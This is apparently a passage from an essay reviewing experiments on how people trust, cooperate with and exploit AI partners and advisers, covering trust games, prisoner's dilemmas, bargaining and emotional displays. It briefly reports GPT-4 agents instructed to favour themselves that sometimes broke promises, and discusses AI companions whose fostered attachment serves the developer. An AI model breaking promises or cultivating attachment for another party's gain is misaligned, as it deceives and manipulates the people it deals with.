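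Participants most trusted the adviser that never recommended killing, and thought it the most likely to be human. Myers and Everett conclude that people prefer consistent advisers even to those that change their minds for a good reason. Their data support this only for the adviser that always refused. Participants did not trust the one that always recommended killing significantly more than the one that was swayed when 1,000 lives were at stake.

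People apply the same test to machines that they apply to one another, and they suspect a machine of failing it before it has given any advice. A participant in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, wrote that a robot adviser "only sees the end goal". This is weaker evidence for the commitment theory than it seems, because an adviser's opinion about a baby in a cellar doesn't show whether it would abandon the person asking.

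People can follow advice from a source they say they do not trust. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants trusted human advisers more than AI, particularly when the advice was consequentialist. But they still moved their judgements towards the AI's recommendations, especially when the advice appealed to duties. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) found that people rated GPT-4's answers to readers' dilemmas as useful as those of The New York Times's ethics columnist. When asked to choose between the two, 57 percent preferred GPT-4's.

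### Choosing between people and machines

Participants risk nothing by giving ratings. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 975 people play a trust game with points at stake, in which the sender, or "selector", could choose a partner. Each selector had 10 points and met a new pair of candidates in each round. The selector could ask both candidates one question, read their replies, and then either give the 10 points to one candidate or keep the points. The experimenters tripled the points a candidate received, and the candidate decided how many of the 30 to return. In the mixed groups, half the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o.

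The bots were much better partners, returning 19.1 points on average in the first study, compared with 11.4 for human candidates in the same groups. Yet when nobody knew which candidates were bots, selectors chose humans 45 percent of the time and bots 41 percent. Selectors could have identified the bots by their replies, which were more than twice as long as the humans'. Picking whoever wrote more would have found a bot in 95 percent of the rounds that had one. Instead, selectors mixed up the two records and credited humans with the bots' generosity, expecting 12.8 points from humans and 13.7 from bots.

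In the second study, some groups saw an icon showing who was a bot:

| Identity disclosed | Chose a bot | Chose a human | Kept the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two rounds | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| Last five rounds | 54% | 39% | 7% |

Selectors were reluctant to choose bots in the early rounds, even though they expected at least as much from bots as from humans. They seem to have wanted something from a partner besides points, or to have disliked dealing with a machine. Choosing humans lost them points, because bots in these groups returned about 7 points more than humans did on a stake of 10. By the final round, selectors expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from humans, according to *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a shorter account of the experiments by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues. They had also learned to take a bot's promise at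 face value and to discount a human's.

A track record can therefore partly substitute for a visible emotion, provided people know whose record it is. It may even be more informative about machines than about people. Selectors kept meeting new candidates, so they were learning about bots in general, and the behavior of one copy of GPT-4o is good evidence of how the next will behave. But the points were worth nothing to these bots, so selectors couldn't learn how the bots would act if they had something to gain by keeping them.

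Competition did not make the human candidates more generous, although the example of the birds growing longer tails suggests it should have. In the second study they returned less in later rounds, which made up for being chosen less often. One reason may be that selectors could not recognise individual candidates later, so a generous candidate improved only the reputation of humans in general.

Repeated interaction doesn't always reduce the disadvantage of being seen as AI. In Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split. Every player was human, but the screen labelled some as AI. In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18 percent less. Others left them out of slightly more agreements, but most of the gap came from their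 smaller shares when they were included. The gap hardly changed over ten rounds with the same partners.

Participants in Jiang's experiment could learn that the bots returned far more than people did, whereas the players labelled as AI in the other experiment were people bargaining as they normally would. Behaving as well as a human may not be enough to overcome the label. The penalty was about as large when participants read that the AI was bargaining on behalf of a person, so if Ann sent an AI assistant to negotiate for her, she might be the one who earned less.

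### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

In 2021, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues found that people trusted AI partners to be as cooperative as humans but were more willing to exploit them. A later study, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, found that this greater willingness to exploit AI does not appear in every country.

In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with language models. They recruited 1,152 students in China to play ten prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner and a short chat beforehand. Some played other people, while others played versions of GPT-4 instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair. The "fair" version was told to balance its own interest with the common one while slightly favouring itself.

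When students knew whether they were playing with an AI agent or a person, they cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agents than with other people. They did so even though those agents kept every promise and the students rated them as more trustworthy than people. Only the fair agents, which sometimes broke their promises, got about as much cooperation as humans did.

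Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot does this to a program that always cooperates. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agents did better because, like people, they withdrew cooperation that wasn't returned. Since they assigned students to agents at random, the agents' instructions probably caused the difference. It is less clear whether the broken promises helped, because that link is only a correlation.

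People cooperate more with machines when exploiting them has consequences. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma of unknown length against a chatbot that followed the rule it announced and rarely defected first. They cooperated 49 percent of the time without any communication, and 84 percent after a single exchange of messages before play, which was no lower than with a human partner. This shows that people understood the chatbot's rule, but they may not have felt any obligation to it, since a player who cheats in such a game can lose the partner's cooperation later. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners assumed to be machines*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues found that the gap between human and machine partners in a group game closed only when players could both reward and punish one another.

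People also don't usually exploit AI partners. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) asked people what they expected their partner to do in a prisoner's dilemma. Nearly half expected cooperation and cooperated, and about a quarter expected defection and defected. Fewer expected cooperation and then defected, whether the partner was labelled human or AI.

People also expect language models to reason well. In *Human Trust of AI Agents*, Schneier describes an experiment with a game in which the winner is the player who guesses closest to a fraction of the average guess, such as two-thirds. If everyone reasons perfectly, they all choose zero. People chose lower numbers against language models than against humans, mainly because more of them chose zero. The researchers conclude that people expect both rationality and cooperation from these models. Under Frank's theory,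 it is odd to expect both unless people think the models care about more than their own payoffs.

### Smiles that a programmer chose

In the early 2010s, Celso de Melo, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against animated characters that followed the same strategy and differed only in their expressions. People cooperated more with a character that looked sorry after exploiting them than with one that looked pleased. In de Melo's later study, *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, people played 20 rounds for tickets in a $30 lottery. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, his results showed that people cooperated with machines that showed joy or sadness about as much as with other people, and more than with machines that showed no emotion.

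In *Emotional Expression in Simple Line Drawings of a Robot's Face*, people offered more to a robot whose simple drawn face changed expression than to one whose face stayed still.

People responded to the animated characters' facial expressions even though the characters were perfect mimics. A programmer can pair any face with any strategy, so the expressions could not commit the machine to anything.

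*The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* paired emotion expressions with two strategies, one generous and one designed to extort more than its share. The expressions affected people's cooperation with the generous player but not with the extortionate one, apparently because people doubted that its feelings were genuine.

People can also respond to a smile without believing the feeling behind it. In a repeated game, both players can gain by cooperating, and a smile may just help them agree to do so. This explanation is closer to Ross and Dumouchel's view of emotions as social signals than to Frank's view. It less easily explains the higher offers made to the robot, because the responder's changing face gave the proposer no cooperative plan to join.

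The effect is also unreliable. Wang and colleagues reviewed attempts to make machines more human and concluded that emotional expressions and human-like faces have had little effect. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which a chatbot's conversational style wasn't enough by itself to make people trust it.

Still, people look for signs of care. In a study of investment advice covered by PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner*, people generally preferred their romantic partner's advice to an AI's. The feeling that the adviser cared about their finances mattered most, ahead of its ability to analyse data. Giving the AI a name was enough to reduce their reluctance, although naming a machine takes almost no effort.

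### Who is committed to whom

Bob's love for Ann makes him reliable to her, but with a machine, the feeling may be entirely on the human side. Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, consider robots that show a sense of commitment and robots that produce one in people. A robot could produce one without showing one. They note that a sense of commitment can make people work harder for someone else's goals and rely more on that person's or robot's help. This can happen without a promise, and Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment*, set out to explain how people come to sense commitments that are only implicit.

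Suppose Bob grows attached to an AI companion. His attachment may keep him from looking at rival products, as infatuation keeps a lover from looking for someone else, and may make him feel guilty about cancelling his subscription. This would make him a dependable partner in Frank's sense, but his loyalty benefits the developer, which has made no similar commitment to him. He may also rely on the companion more because he feels attached to it, even though his feelings aren't evidence of how it will behave.

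In the games, people mostly felt less bound to machines than to one another. Wang's students broke promises to every kind of agent more often than to people. But they played with strangers for ten rounds, which is weak evidence of how bound someone feels to an AI companion they have talked to every night for a year.
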